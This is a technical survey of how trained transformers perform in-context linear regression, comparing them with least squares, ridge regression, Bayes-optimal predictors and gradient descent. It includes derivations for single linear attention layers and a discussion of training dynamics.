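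The way a reference algorithm's best-fitting setting changes can be better evidence than how closely the algorithm matches the network. If the network behaves like the Bayes-optimal predictor, the best-fitting $\lambda$ should rise in proportion to the noise variance. If the network's layers and a solver's steps progress at the same rate, the best-matching number of steps should rise linearly with depth. However, two solvers with similar rates can produce similar lines. Fu and colleagues found a linear trend for Newton's iteration and another for BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the loss's curvature. They therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, one that uses curvature as well as slope.

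### Why accurate predictors must agree

The square root of SPD is a distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality. Let $a$ and $b$ be the root-mean-square errors of two predictors, measured against the noiseless answer $w^\top x_\star$. Then

$$|a - b| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{SPD}} \;\le\; a + b .$$

If both predictors have a mean squared error of 0.01, then $a = b = 0.1$ and SPD cannot exceed 0.04, however different their methods are. The last pair in the table reaches this limit.

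Without noise and with at least $d$ linearly independent inputs, least squares recovers $w$ exactly. Then $b = 0$, and the SPD between the network and least squares equals the network's squared error. The SPD would be the same for any other exact method, such as gradient descent run to convergence or a method that solves for $w$ from the first $d$ examples and ignores the rest. A tiny SPD in these contexts therefore shows only that the network is accurate, which its error curve already shows.

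Candidate algorithms can give different estimates when the labels are noisy or when there are too few examples to determine the weights. Suppose $d = 1$ and two examples with $x = 1$ have the labels 2.2 and 1.8. Least squares estimates a weight of 2.0, while a method that uses only the first example estimates 2.2. Without noise, the labels would be equal, and so would the estimates. In underdetermined contexts, like the one in the worked example, even least squares, ridge regression and a single gradient step give different estimates.

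But even in those contexts, one comparison adds nothing to the error curve. Let $M$ be the network's prediction, $y$ the label and $B$ the Bayes-optimal prediction, which is the mean of $y$ given the prompt. For any given prompt, $M - B$ is a fixed number and $B - y$ averages zero, so their product averages zero too. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(M-y)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(B-y)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(M-B)^2\bigr].$$

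The last term is the SPD between the network and the Bayes-optimal predictor. A network whose error is 0.01 above the minimum therefore has an SPD of exactly 0.01, however it computes its predictions. On the training distribution, if a network closely matches optimally tuned ridge regression, or least squares when there is no noise, this shows that training nearly minimised the loss, but it isn't separate evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

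The identity holds only if the reference is optimal for the test data. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) describes a benchmark whose reference did not meet this condition. Of the 80 scored runs, 39 predicted the benchmark's actual sequences better than the reference did. The paper therefore treats its score as a measure of agreement, not predictive skill, and notes that a different reference could change the ranking of models.

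### Scale, averages and the nearest match

An SPD of 0.08 is hard to interpret without a scale, so Akyürek and colleagues divide SPD by the dimension. The labels in their set-up have variance $d$, so a normalised value of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 per cent of the labels' standard deviation. They describe values below 0.01 as close agreement with least squares. Hill and colleagues stress that, on familiar inputs with many examples, their transformers' error was orders of magnitude above that of least squares. Both can hold because least squares without noise is exact apart from rounding. A network's error curve can therefore appear to match the least squares curve on a linear axis but lie far above it on a logarithmic axis.

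The distances between the reference algorithms are a more useful scale. If ridge regression and least squares differ by an SPD of 0.005 on the test prompts, and a network has an SPD of 0.01 from each, there is little reason to prefer one of them as a description of the network.

A mean SPD can also hide rare failures. A value of 0.01 could come from a gap of 0.1 on every prompt, or from a gap of 10 on one prompt in 10,000 and perfect agreement on the rest. Similarly, Akyürek and colleagues averaged SPD over the underdetermined contexts when they studied noise and network size, so those averages do not show how the fit changes between one example and seven.

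Comparing a transformer with a list of algorithms always produces a closest match, even if none of them fits. For one-layer networks, Akyürek and colleagues found that a single gradient step was the closest candidate, but that the fit was poor in absolute terms. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), which studies sequence prediction instead of regression, maps the regions where a transformer behaves like one of four reference predictors. It plots the divergence from each predictor, which shows how well the closest one fits.

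Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reduce a comparison with two references to a single number. One reference, $G$, is Bayes-optimal for new tasks, which in regression means ridge regression. The other, $M$, is Bayes-optimal if every task comes from the finite list used in training. For a network $h$ and a distance $D$, their relative distance is

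$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{D(h,G) - D(h,M)}{D(G,M)}\right),$$

which is 0 for a network identical to $G$ and 1 for one identical to $M$. A network halfway between them scores 0.5, but so does any network equally far from both. Now put $G$ at 0 on a line, $M$ at 1 and the network at −5. The distances are 5 and 6, and the score is 0, as if the network were $G$ itself. Wurgaft and colleagues report the absolute distances as well, which removes the ambiguity.

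### Testing a whole family of algorithms

A more recent test does not need a particular reference algorithm. Ridge regression predicts

$$\sum_i a_i y_i, \qquad a = X(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} x_\star ,$$

so the weight $a_i$ on each label depends on the inputs and the query but not on the labels. The same is true of least squares, and of gradient descent from zero with a fixed step size and number of steps. In all of them, changing one label never alters the influence of another. A network that breaks this rule is not running any of these methods, whatever the hyperparameters.

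*The Standardization Trap* (Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan, 2026) tests for fixed weights of this kind in tabular foundation models, networks that predict a column of a table from labelled rows in the prompt. With fixed weights, the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the prediction with respect to the labels is zero. But checking whether $H$ is zero can wrongly reject fixed weights in these models, because the software around them first rescales the labels to mean zero and a fixed norm $r$. Adding the term $q(\|y\|^2 - r^2)$ to a fixed-weight predictor adds $2qI$ to $H$ but leaves its actual predictions unchanged, because the term is zero for every label vector that the network can receive.

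To correct for this, Nguyen and colleagues use a projection $P$ that keeps only label changes compatible with the rescaling, up to second-order terms. With $n$ labels, they compute

$$T = PHP - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(PHP)}{n-2}\,P .$$

The extra term contributes $2qP$ to $PHP$. Since $2qP$ has trace $2q(n-2)$, the subtraction removes it completely. If $T$ is not zero, the predictor does not use fixed weights. A second statistic also removes from $T$ anything that could come from transforming each label separately, such as by damping extreme values. If anything remains, one label changes the influence of another. No conclusion follows if either statistic is zero.

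Nguyen and colleagues examined five models, and all of them failed both tests on all four datasets. Even so, a fixed-weight predictor fitted to a model's outputs explained a median of 72 per cent of the variation in those outputs when the labels came from the same task. The failures also do not rule out methods that use the labels to choose their own settings, such as Bai and colleagues' construction, which selects a ridge penalty from the context.

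A similar problem arises in noiseless regression. With more than $d$ examples, the labels $Xw$ lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace of the possible label vectors, and derivatives in directions outside it describe contexts that never occurred in training. Because the subspace is flat, projecting $H$ onto it is enough to remove these derivatives.

Hill and colleagues propose a metric based on the network's internal representations of a prompt, rather than on a comparison with any algorithm. For inputs from the training distribution, these representations tend to share their top two singular vectors, the main directions in which they vary. Other inputs do not produce this pattern. The metric measures the pattern's presence and correlates strongly with low loss, so it may help to predict where a network will fail.

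### What a report of agreement should contain

Given these limits, a single similarity score is not enough to support a claim that a network matches an algorithm. A useful report would give:

- the SPD for each context length on a logarithmic scale, next to the errors of the network and of the reference on the same prompts;
- the SPD between the candidate algorithms, which shows whether the test could have told them apart;
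- every hyperparameter that the researchers fitted, and how well the same value works on new prompts;
- the largest gaps or a high percentile, as well as the mean;
- the covariance of the queries, with separate results for directions in which the training inputs hardly vary.

A comparison with a reference algorithm should include prompts from outside the training distribution, because a low training loss implies agreement with the Bayes-optimal predictor only within that distribution. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that two algorithms could match on all of the paper's similarity measures and still differ. They therefore enlarged the inputs and the task weights, applied the trained layer repeatedly, and averaged its weights with those of their construction to see whether the loss changed.

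## How closely do trained transformers match least squares and ridge regression?

Large transformers predict almost as well as possible on new prompts from the training distribution. Measurements from 2022 established this, and later work has repeated them for other kinds of tasks.

### Error on noiseless problems

Garg and colleagues tested their 12-layer network on new, noiseless problems with dimension $d = 20$. They divided the squared error by $d$, so a method that always predicts zero has an error of 1. The table shows the network's average error over 1,280 prompts. It also shows the error of one gradient step from zero with the best step size for each context length $n$, which is $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ in expectation on standard normal inputs.

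| Method | Error after 20 examples | Error after 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 1 | 1 |
| Best single gradient step | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 |

Garg and colleagues describe the network as performing comparably to least squares. Errors of 0.02 and 0.0006 mean that its predictions typically miss by 14 and 2.4 per cent of the labels' standard deviation, respectively. Errors of this size may not matter in practice, but the way they shrink is evidence that the network is not an exact solver. The first 20 examples determine $w$, so the next 20 do not improve least squares, yet they reduce the network's error by a factor of about 33.

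An approximate solver would also be less accurate with 20 inputs than with 40. With 20 standard normal inputs in 20 dimensions, the condition number of $X^\top X$ is typically around 5,000, because the inputs barely cover some directions. With 40 inputs, it is around 30, which makes the problem much easier for a method with few steps or limited precision. Many approximate methods share this pattern, so it doesn't identify which one the network uses.

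Removing the remaining error would also barely lower the training loss. Least squares itself has an average error of 0.256 over contexts of 0 to 40 examples, all of it from contexts with fewer than 20 examples. The network's error of 0.0006 at 40 examples adds only 0.000015 to that average. Garg and colleagues found that a transformer's error after $2d$ examples fell as they increased the number of parameters from 0.2 million to 9.5 million, and rose with the dimension.

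### Could the network have memorised its tasks?

The network was trained on 32 million weight vectors, so it might in principle store them and look up the closest one. To estimate how well this could work, Garg and colleagues drew 32 million random vectors and found the nearest one to each of a set of new test vectors. The average error was 0.216, about 360 times the network's error at 40 examples. The calculation favours memorisation, because it chooses the stored vector using the true $w$, which the network never receives. With 10,000 stored vectors, the error rises to 0.505, yet a network trained on only 10,000 weight vectors did almost as well as the original.

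This rules out looking up a single stored task. A network could still combine stored vectors, since some weighted sum of 20 linearly independent ones equals any $w$. But finding the coefficients is itself a regression problem, so the network would need a method for solving it.

To examine how the network's prediction depends on the query, Garg and colleagues kept the examples fixed and differentiated the prediction with respect to the query. For least squares, this derivative is the projection of $w$ onto the span of the inputs. The network's derivative pointed in almost exactly the same direction at every context length. They normalised both vectors, so the comparison does not measure how much the network shrinks its estimate. They also plotted predictions along a random direction for three prompts. The slopes were close to those of least squares when the query's norm was not far from the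 norms common in training.

### Agreement in eight dimensions

Akyürek and colleagues compared the predictions of a 16-layer transformer with those of standard regression algorithms on noiseless 8-dimensional problems. The mean squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of least squares, divided by the dimension $d$, was below 0.01 for almost every context length. The predictions of nearest neighbours and a single gradient step were clearly further from the transformer's. When the context had fewer examples than dimensions, so that many weight vectors fit the examples exactly, the transformer's predictions consistently followed those of the shortest such vector.

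A threshold of 0.01 is too coarse to separate some of the candidates. Suppose a context has four orthogonal inputs, each with squared length 8, which is the average for $d = 8$. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ then multiplies the least squares weights by $\tfrac{8}{9}$, and the normalised SPD between the two methods is about 0.006. Contexts with close to eight examples separate the two methods better, because the inputs vary little in some directions and ridge regression shrinks the estimate strongly there.

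Unlike least squares and ridge regression, the network also made predictions that were not exactly linear in the query. When Akyürek and colleagues fitted a linear rule to the predictions, the fit improved only gradually as the context approached eight examples. The SPD can still be small despite this nonlinearity, because after one example the predictions of least squares have only an eighth of the labels' variance. A nonlinear part with a normalised size of 0.01 would then be 8 per cent of the variance of the predictions.

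In a sharper test with noisy labels, Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the variance $\tau^2$ of the task weights. In every case, the network most closely matched ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty, $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. A method that always computed least squares could not have produced this result.

Someone using ridge regression can change $\lambda$ at any time, but a trained network has no such setting. It outputs its prediction directly, so training fixes how it weighs prior knowledge against the evidence in the prompt (*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, 2026).

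### What smaller networks match

Akyürek and colleagues also trained networks of different depths on noiseless problems, choosing the best width and number of heads for each depth. In underdetermined contexts, the reference algorithm closest to one-layer networks was a single gradient step, though the fit was poor in absolute terms. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

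They describe these stages as algorithmic phases, but the closest match depends on which algorithms are compared. Their candidates included one gradient step on the whole context and one pass through the examples one at a time, but not several steps on the whole context. Taking several steps shrinks the estimate much as ridge regression does. In the worked example, two steps with $\eta = 0.25$ predict 0.75, and so does ridge regression with $\lambda = \tfrac{2}{3}$. The labels had no noise, so the optimal ridge penalty was zero. The networks with two to four layers may therefore have been computing an unfinished approximation to least squares rather than applying a ridge penalty.

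Networks also had to be wide enough before they started to resemble ridge regression, with a width of 16 for 8-dimensional problems and 32 for 16-dimensional ones. Storing the inverse matrix in the Sherman–Morrison construction would alone take 64 and 256 entries respectively, so Akyürek and colleagues conclude that trained networks use their space more efficiently than the construction does.

### Why any well-trained network should match

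On these tasks, ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ minimises the training loss, so any network whose loss is close enough to the minimum must make nearly the same predictions. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) uses this reasoning to explain in-context learning in general. This explanation assumes that the network is flexible enough for one set of weights to give the best prediction for every prompt.

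The argument doesn't depend on attention or gradient steps, so a recurrent network with a low enough loss would also agree with ridge regression, whether it inverted a matrix or used a procedure that nobody has named. The preference for short weight vectors also comes from the training tasks, whose weights are centred on zero with equal variance in every direction. The argument doesn't guarantee that training will reach the minimum loss, but the experiments show that ordinary training of a large transformer gets close.

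Small networks may be unable to represent the optimal predictor. Panwar and colleagues hypothesize that shallow transformers resemble gradient descent because it may be the best approximation to Bayesian prediction that they can represent, and support this with results from earlier papers. A direct test would have to compare gradient descent with other predictors that a network of the same size can represent.

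### Changing the tasks changes the match

If the training distribution explains the match, then a network trained on different tasks should match a different predictor. Suppose every weight is either 1 or −1, and the context has one example, $x = (1, 2)$ with $y = 3$. The only such weight vector that fits is $w = (1, 1)$, so the correct prediction for the query $(1, 0)$ is 1. Least squares gives the shorter vector $(0.6, 1.2)$ and predicts 0.6.

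Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on several such families of tasks, mostly in 20 dimensions. They compared the networks with the exact Bayes-optimal predictor where they could compute it, and otherwise with a numerical approximation or a strong specialised method. The table also includes a related result for sparse weights from Garg and colleagues, who compared their transformer with Lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.

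| Weights in the training tasks | Reference | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | Least squares and ridge regression | Similar errors and implied weights | Panwar and colleagues |
| Normal, with variances proportional to $1/i^2$ | Exact Bayes-optimal predictor | Nearly identical implied weights at every context length | Panwar and colleagues |
| All 1 or −1, in 8 dimensions | Numerical approximation to the Bayes-optimal predictor | Similar errors | Panwar and colleagues |
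| All but 3 of 20 equal to zero | Lasso | After 5 and 10 examples, errors of 0.58 and 0.09, against 0.62 and 0.08 for Lasso | Garg and colleagues |

On sparse tasks, a network can have a lower error than Lasso, as it did after five examples, because Lasso is not the Bayes-optimal predictor for those tasks. The networks also needed fewer examples than least squares in the other families with structured weights, so it would be misleading to say that transformers generally tend to learn least squares.

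Panwar and colleagues used a mixture of two equally likely groups of 10-dimensional regression problems. The first weight is 3 in one group and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine weights are standard normal in both. For each group, the Bayes-optimal predictor is a form of ridge regression that shrinks the weights towards the group's mean. For the mixture, it is the average of these two predictors, weighted by the probability of each group given the context.

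After one example, let $x_1$ be the first entry of the input and $s^2$ the sum of the squares of the other nine. The difference between the probabilities of the two groups is $\tanh(3x_1y/s^2)$, so the mean of the first weight is

$$3\tanh\!\left(\frac{3x_1 y}{s^2}\right).$$

With $x_1 = 1$, $s^2 = 9$ and $y = 3$, this gives 2.28. Doubling the label to 6 raises the estimate only to 2.89, whereas ordinary ridge regression would double it whatever the value of $\lambda$. The transformer's implied weights were almost identical to those of the optimal mixture at every context length.

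Bai and colleagues interpret similar behaviour as the selection of an algorithm from the context. Panwar and colleagues reply that no separate selection step is needed, because the weighted average moves gradually towards the right group as examples arrive. The network's outputs alone cannot show how it computes them, because a network that first worked out the probabilities and then combined two solutions would give the same answers.

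None of these Bayes-optimal predictors depends on the order of the examples. For standard normal weights, Panwar and colleagues tried 20 orderings at each context length, and the network's error hardly changed. The architecture does not guarantee this, because each position can read only from itself and earlier positions, so the network must have learned it in training.

### When the rule changes within the prompt

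*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to prompts that contain two regression problems in succession. The paper's GPT-2-style transformers were trained on prompts of 30 pairs. A weight vector $w_1$ generates the labels up to a change point, and $w_2$ generates the rest. In training, the change point was equally likely to be any number from 10 to 20. The tests fixed it at 12 and averaged the error at each position over 5,000 prompts.

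Ridge regression on the whole context would mix pairs from the two rules, so the best predictor depends on what information the network has about the change point. In one version, the network received the exact change point in advance through its positional encoding, which normally marks each item's place in the sequence. The best method is then ridge regression on only the pairs from the current rule, and the network's error closely followed that method's error.

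In another version, the network received only the range of possible change points. The best predictor then computes a ridge prediction $m_k$ for each possible change point $k$ and averages them:

$$\hat y = \sum_k \alpha_k m_k ,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the probability of $k$ given the examples so far. The network's error closely tracked this average too. A network that received no signal recovered from the change in a similar way to the one that received the range. Dudley and colleagues explain that all training prompts changed between positions 10 and 20, so the network could learn the range from them.

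They also trained a network on tasks in which $w_2$ was close to $-w_1$, so discarding the old examples would waste information. The best method estimates $w_1$ first, then shrinks its estimate of $w_2$ towards the negative of that estimate. If the estimate of $w_1$ is $(1, 1)$, the estimate of $w_2$ starts near $(-1, -1)$. With the change point known in advance, the network closely matched this method as well.

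Dudley and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist when the rules are independent. In their construction, attention accumulates sums of $xx^\top$, $xy$ and $y^2$, and subtracting these sums isolates the examples after each possible change point. Feed-forward layers then approximate the ridge predictions and their probabilities. The number of attention heads grows with the number of possible change points, but a fixed number is enough if the change point is known. The proof's assumptions do not cover the match with $w_2 \approx -w_1$.

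The evidence for these matches is error curves, not numerical distances between predictions. This is less of a weakness than usual when the network is given the change point, because the reference is then Bayes-optimal and the network's excess error equals its squared prediction difference (SPD) from the reference. When the change point is unknown, the two quantities are equal when averaged over all change points from 10 to 20, but not necessarily at 12 alone, where the network and the reference could have equal errors and still make different predictions.

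The size of the error just after the change is also hard to explain. Networks without advance notice of the change still apply the old rule there, and Dudley and colleagues report errors almost ten times the baseline. The baseline is roughly the error of the network given advance notice, which has no examples of the new rule yet, so its best prediction is zero. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent with the same variance, $w_1 - w_2$ has twice the variance of $w_2$, so applying the old rule should produce only about twice the squared error of predicting zero.

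## Does a single attention layer learn gradient descent?

A single layer of linear attention is much easier to study than a large transformer, which has too many weights to inspect one by one. Researchers have compared the layer's trained weights entry by entry with hand-built ones, and have derived a formula for the weights that minimise its training loss.

### The trained layer and a tuned gradient step

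Von Oswald and colleagues trained one such layer on noiseless regression problems with 10 dimensions and 10 examples per prompt. The inputs were uniform between −1 and 1, the task weights were standard normal, and each training step used 2,048 new tasks. They compared the layer with one gradient step from zero, using the step size that gave the lowest average error.

After training, the layer had the same loss as the gradient step. Their predictions were nearly equal, and their sensitivities had a cosine similarity close to 1. Least squares would make no error here, but the best single step leaves about half of the labels' variance unexplained. The layer made the same large errors as the step, so this match is more informative than one between two accurate predictors.

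Von Oswald and colleagues rescaled the trained weights to remove differences that do not affect the output, and found that they also matched the hand-built weights. The product of the key and query matrices was then almost the identity matrix on the inputs, as in the hand-built layer. Averaging the two sets of weights produced a layer with the same loss. This does not always happen when two sets of weights give equal outputs. For example, the pairs $(4, \tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac14, 4)$ both have the product 1, but their average, $(2.125, 2.125)$, has a product of about 4.5.

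Von Oswald and colleagues also tested the layer on unfamiliar data. When the inputs ranged from $-\alpha$ to $\alpha$, the layer's loss followed that of the gradient step, and both rose quickly for $\alpha$ above 1. Doubling every input doubles the correct answer but multiplies the prediction by 8, because the prediction sums products of the query, an example's input and its label. At $\alpha = 2$, a step size tuned for $\alpha = 1$ gives about five times the error of always predicting zero. A second test, which multiplied the task weights by $\alpha$, is weaker evidence. This scaling multiplies both predictions by $\alpha$, so if they agree at $\alpha = 1$, they agree at every other value.

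The attention layer and the gradient step both diverged when applied many times in a row at full strength, because each was optimal for only one step. With every update reduced to 75 per cent of its size, both lowered the loss steadily over 50 steps.

### The architecture fixes the form

A short calculation explains why the match is so close. Let $N$ be the number of examples in a training prompt, and define

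$$S = \frac1N\sum_i x_i x_i^\top, \qquad g = \frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad q = \frac1N\sum_i y_i^2 .$$

With inputs and labels arranged as in the hand-built layer, the prediction is

$$\begin{pmatrix} a^\top & c \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} S & g \\ g^\top & q \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} B \\ b^\top \end{pmatrix} x_\star \;=\; g^\top (cB + ab^\top)\,x_\star \;+\; a^\top S B\, x_\star \;+\; c\,q\,b^\top x_\star ,$$

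where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $B$ come from the trained weights.

In training, $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely. Changing the sign of $w$ flips the signs of the correct answer and $g$ but leaves $S$ and $q$ unchanged. The terms with $S$ and $q$ are therefore uncorrelated with the correct answer and with the first term, so they only add error. The best layer sets both terms to zero and predicts $x_\star^\top A g$ for some fixed matrix $A$. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) use this sign symmetry in their proof in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*.

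The first step of gradient descent from zero moves the weights to a multiple of $g$. The prediction $x_\star^\top A g$ is therefore the result of one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix. This holds for any $A$, so training only has to set its entries.

### The best matrix

Suppose the inputs are normal with mean zero and covariance $\Lambda$, the task weights are standard normal and the labels have no noise. Then $g = Sw$, and the expected squared error is

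$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_\star^\top(AS - I)w)^2\bigr] = \operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Lambda A\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]A^\top\bigr) - 2\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda A\Lambda) + \operatorname{tr}\Lambda .$$

The matrix $S^2$ is an average over pairs of examples. A pair of different examples contributes $\Lambda^2$ on average, and an example paired with itself contributes $2\Lambda^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\Lambda$. Together they give

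$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \Gamma\Lambda, \qquad \Gamma = \Bigl(1 + \frac1N\Bigr)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N}\,I .$$

The error is a convex quadratic function of $A$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $\Lambda A\Gamma\Lambda = \Lambda^2$, so $A = \Gamma^{-1}$ and the best prediction is

$$x_\star^\top\, \Gamma^{-1}\, \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i .$$

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proved that weights with this matrix are a global minimum. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proved that training from a suitable starting point converges to these weights.

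Von Oswald and colleagues drew their inputs from a uniform distribution rather than a normal one, which changes $\mathbb{E}[S^2]$ but leaves it a multiple of the identity. The best $A$ is also still a multiple of the identity. Searching for the best step size and training the layer therefore minimised the same loss, and both could reach the same optimum, so a successfully trained layer had to match gradient descent with the best step size.

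### What the matrix stores

In the set-up with 20 dimensions, 40 examples and $\Lambda = I$, $\Gamma$ is $1.525\,I$, so the layer multiplies $g$ by 0.656. The layer therefore takes the best single gradient step for contexts of that length.

The factor 0.656 depends on the length of the training prompts. As a test prompt grows, $g$ approaches $w$, but the layer still multiplies $g$ by 0.656. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, longer test prompts remove only part of the error. The rest shrinks in proportion to $1/N^2$ as the training prompt length $N$ grows.

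When the directions have different variances, an ordinary gradient step performs badly. In two dimensions with variances 4 and 1, $g$ is $(4w_1, w_2)$ on average, and no single step size can correct both entries. For $N = 10$, $\Gamma^{-1}$ has diagonal entries 0.204 and 0.625, so the average estimate is $(0.82\,w_1,\ 0.63\,w_2)$. These estimates are below the true weights because $\Gamma$ includes the term $(\operatorname{tr}\Lambda/N)\,I$, which Ahn and colleagues describe as a regulariser. It shrinks the estimate most in directions with little variance, and its effect fades as $N$ grows. For $N = 1{,}000$, the average estimate is $(0.998\,w_1,\ 0.994\,w_2)$.

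Ridge regression also shrinks low-variance directions most, but the amount depends on the inputs in the prompt, whereas the layer applies the same matrix to every prompt. Mahankali and colleagues explain that the layer cannot match ridge regression exactly because the ridge solution requires the inverse of $X^\top X + \sigma^2 I$, while the layer's implied weights are at most quadratic in the example inputs. On their data, one gradient step is the closest the layer can get to the Bayes-optimal predictor.

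The best matrix also depends on the task weights and the noise. For standard normal inputs and weights with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the optimal step size of Mahankali and colleagues is $1/(N + d + 1 + \sigma^2)$ on the summed loss. With $N = 16$, $d = 8$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the noise lowers the step size by only 1 per cent.

| Training inputs | Training tasks | Best matrix $A$ | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
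| Normal, covariance $\Lambda$ | Standard normal weights, no noise | $\Gamma^{-1}$ | Ahn and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Standard normal | Standard normal weights, noise $\sigma^2$ | $\frac{N}{N+d+1+\sigma^2}\,I$ | Mahankali and colleagues |
| Normal, covariance $\Lambda$ | Normal weights with covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$, noise $\sigma^2$ | $\frac{N}{N+d+1+\sigma^2}\,\Lambda^{-1}$ | Mahankali and colleagues |
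| Standard normal | Random nonlinear functions with no preferred direction or sign | A multiple of $I$ | Mahankali and colleagues |

When the task weights have covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$, every direction contributes equally to the labels, and low-variance directions are no longer shrunk more than the others. In the two-dimensional example without noise, the average estimate becomes $(0.77\,w_1,\ 0.77\,w_2)$.

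The nonlinear tasks include the outputs of deep neural networks with random weights. Even on these tasks, the best layer takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss, and only the step size can change. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the labels. So a layer that behaves like gradient descent is no evidence that its training tasks were linear.

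### How training reaches the minimum

The loss is a simple function of $A$, but training adjusts the factors of $A$, and the loss is not convex in those factors. Zhang and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on an unlimited supply of tasks. Their theorem requires small initial weights in a particular pattern, with zeros wherever the final solution has zeros.

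The one-dimensional case shows what happens. Here $A$ is a product $p$ of two trained numbers, one from the scores and one from the values. If they start out equal and the inputs have variance $\lambda$, the equations of Zhang and colleagues reduce to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\lambda^2\, p\,(1 - \Gamma p) .$$

A small $p$ grows exponentially and then levels off at $1/\Gamma$. The loss barely changes at first because $p$ is still tiny, then falls quickly. If $p$ starts at zero, it stays there. A larger input variance speeds up the growth.

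Von Oswald and colleagues saw training plateaus with some random seeds. The loss hardly moved for a long time, then dropped suddenly to the loss reached by one step of gradient descent. Adding a second attention head to the layer removed the plateaus. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes the same drop as an escape from one set of fixed points (weights at which the gradient is zero) to another. One such set lies near small initial weights.

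The experiments used the Adam optimiser and ordinary random initial weights, which the theorem does not cover. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained layers on fixed sets of tasks. The layer did not align with gradient descent when trained on only 128 tasks, but it aligned almost perfectly when trained on more than about 2,000.

Zhang and colleagues treat the product of the key and query matrices as a single matrix, but real transformers train the two separately. According to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), Zhang, Singh, Latham and Saxe (2025) compared the two versions of linear attention and found that they can follow markedly different paths as they learn. If each head has one key vector $k$ and one query vector $r$, its score is $(k^\top x_i)(r^\top x_\star)$ and it adds a rank-one matrix to $A$. The layer then needs $d$ heads to build $\Gamma^{-1}$. With fewer heads,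 it can correct the estimate in only some directions.

In the analysis of separate weights in *Data Distribution as a Lever*, only one head changes at a time. The order in which heads learn also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that changes how updates are spread across directions, and finds that it trains all the heads at once. If training stops early, a layer could therefore implement different incomplete steps depending on the optimiser.

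Training follows a much simpler path from some initial weights. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) initializes the key and query matrices to a small multiple of the identity. Training then only rescales the features along fixed principal directions, and each direction develops separately.

### Softmax attention

The theorems above concern linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match the loss of a gradient step. When the context contains only one example, the softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever the query is. A head that attends only to the context therefore makes the same prediction for the queries $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, whereas a gradient step predicts opposite values.

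With more examples, two heads can approximate the step. If the scores $s_i$ are small, $\exp(s_i)$ is close to $1 + s_i$, and the softmax weight on example $i$ is close to $(1 + s_i - \bar s)/n$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. One head then returns approximately

$$\bar y + \frac1n\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)\,y_i .$$

A second head with opposite scores and opposite values cancels $\bar y$ and doubles the sum. If the scores are proportional to $x_i^\top x_\star$, the two heads together subtract the mean from the inputs and take a gradient step on the centered inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues found a similar cancellation in trained weights, where the two heads had unwanted off-diagonal entries of nearly equal size and opposite sign. The second head reduced the loss sharply and improved the alignment, but the layer still had difficulty matching the gradient step.

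*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) analyses the training dynamics of two-head softmax attention and writes the multi-head model as a sum of kernel regressors. A kernel regressor predicts a weighted average of the labels, with weights that depend on how similar each input is to the query. Gradient descent describes a softmax head well only while its attention scores are small. When the scores are large, the head puts nearly all its weight on one example, so its output is close to that example's label.

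### In what sense is this a known algorithm?

Once training has removed the terms with $S$ and $q$, a linear attention layer's output equals a preconditioned gradient step on every prompt, however large or unusual the inputs are. Few results about larger networks are nearly as strong.

But a layer with the same zeros and a random matrix $A$ would also take a preconditioned gradient step, although the step would be useless. It would therefore overstate the result to say that training selected gradient descent from many possible algorithms. Training finds $\Gamma^{-1}$, whose entries summarize properties of the training distribution: the input covariance, the prompt length and, in the more general results, the task weights and the noise.

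Someone who uses gradient descent on a regression problem can choose a step size for that problem and repeat the step until the error stops falling. The layer takes only one step, with constants that training fitted to the average problem. Unlike least squares, which calculates an inverse from the inputs in the prompt, the layer applies a stored approximate inverse of the training covariance, even to prompts whose inputs have a different covariance.

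## Do the layers of a deep transformer act as steps of a solver?

One layer of linear attention can take only one gradient step, which leaves a large error even on noiseless problems. Transformers with 12 or 16 layers come close to least squares. One explanation is that each layer performs another step of an iterative solver. If so, a prediction taken from the middle of the network should resemble the answer of a solver that stopped early.

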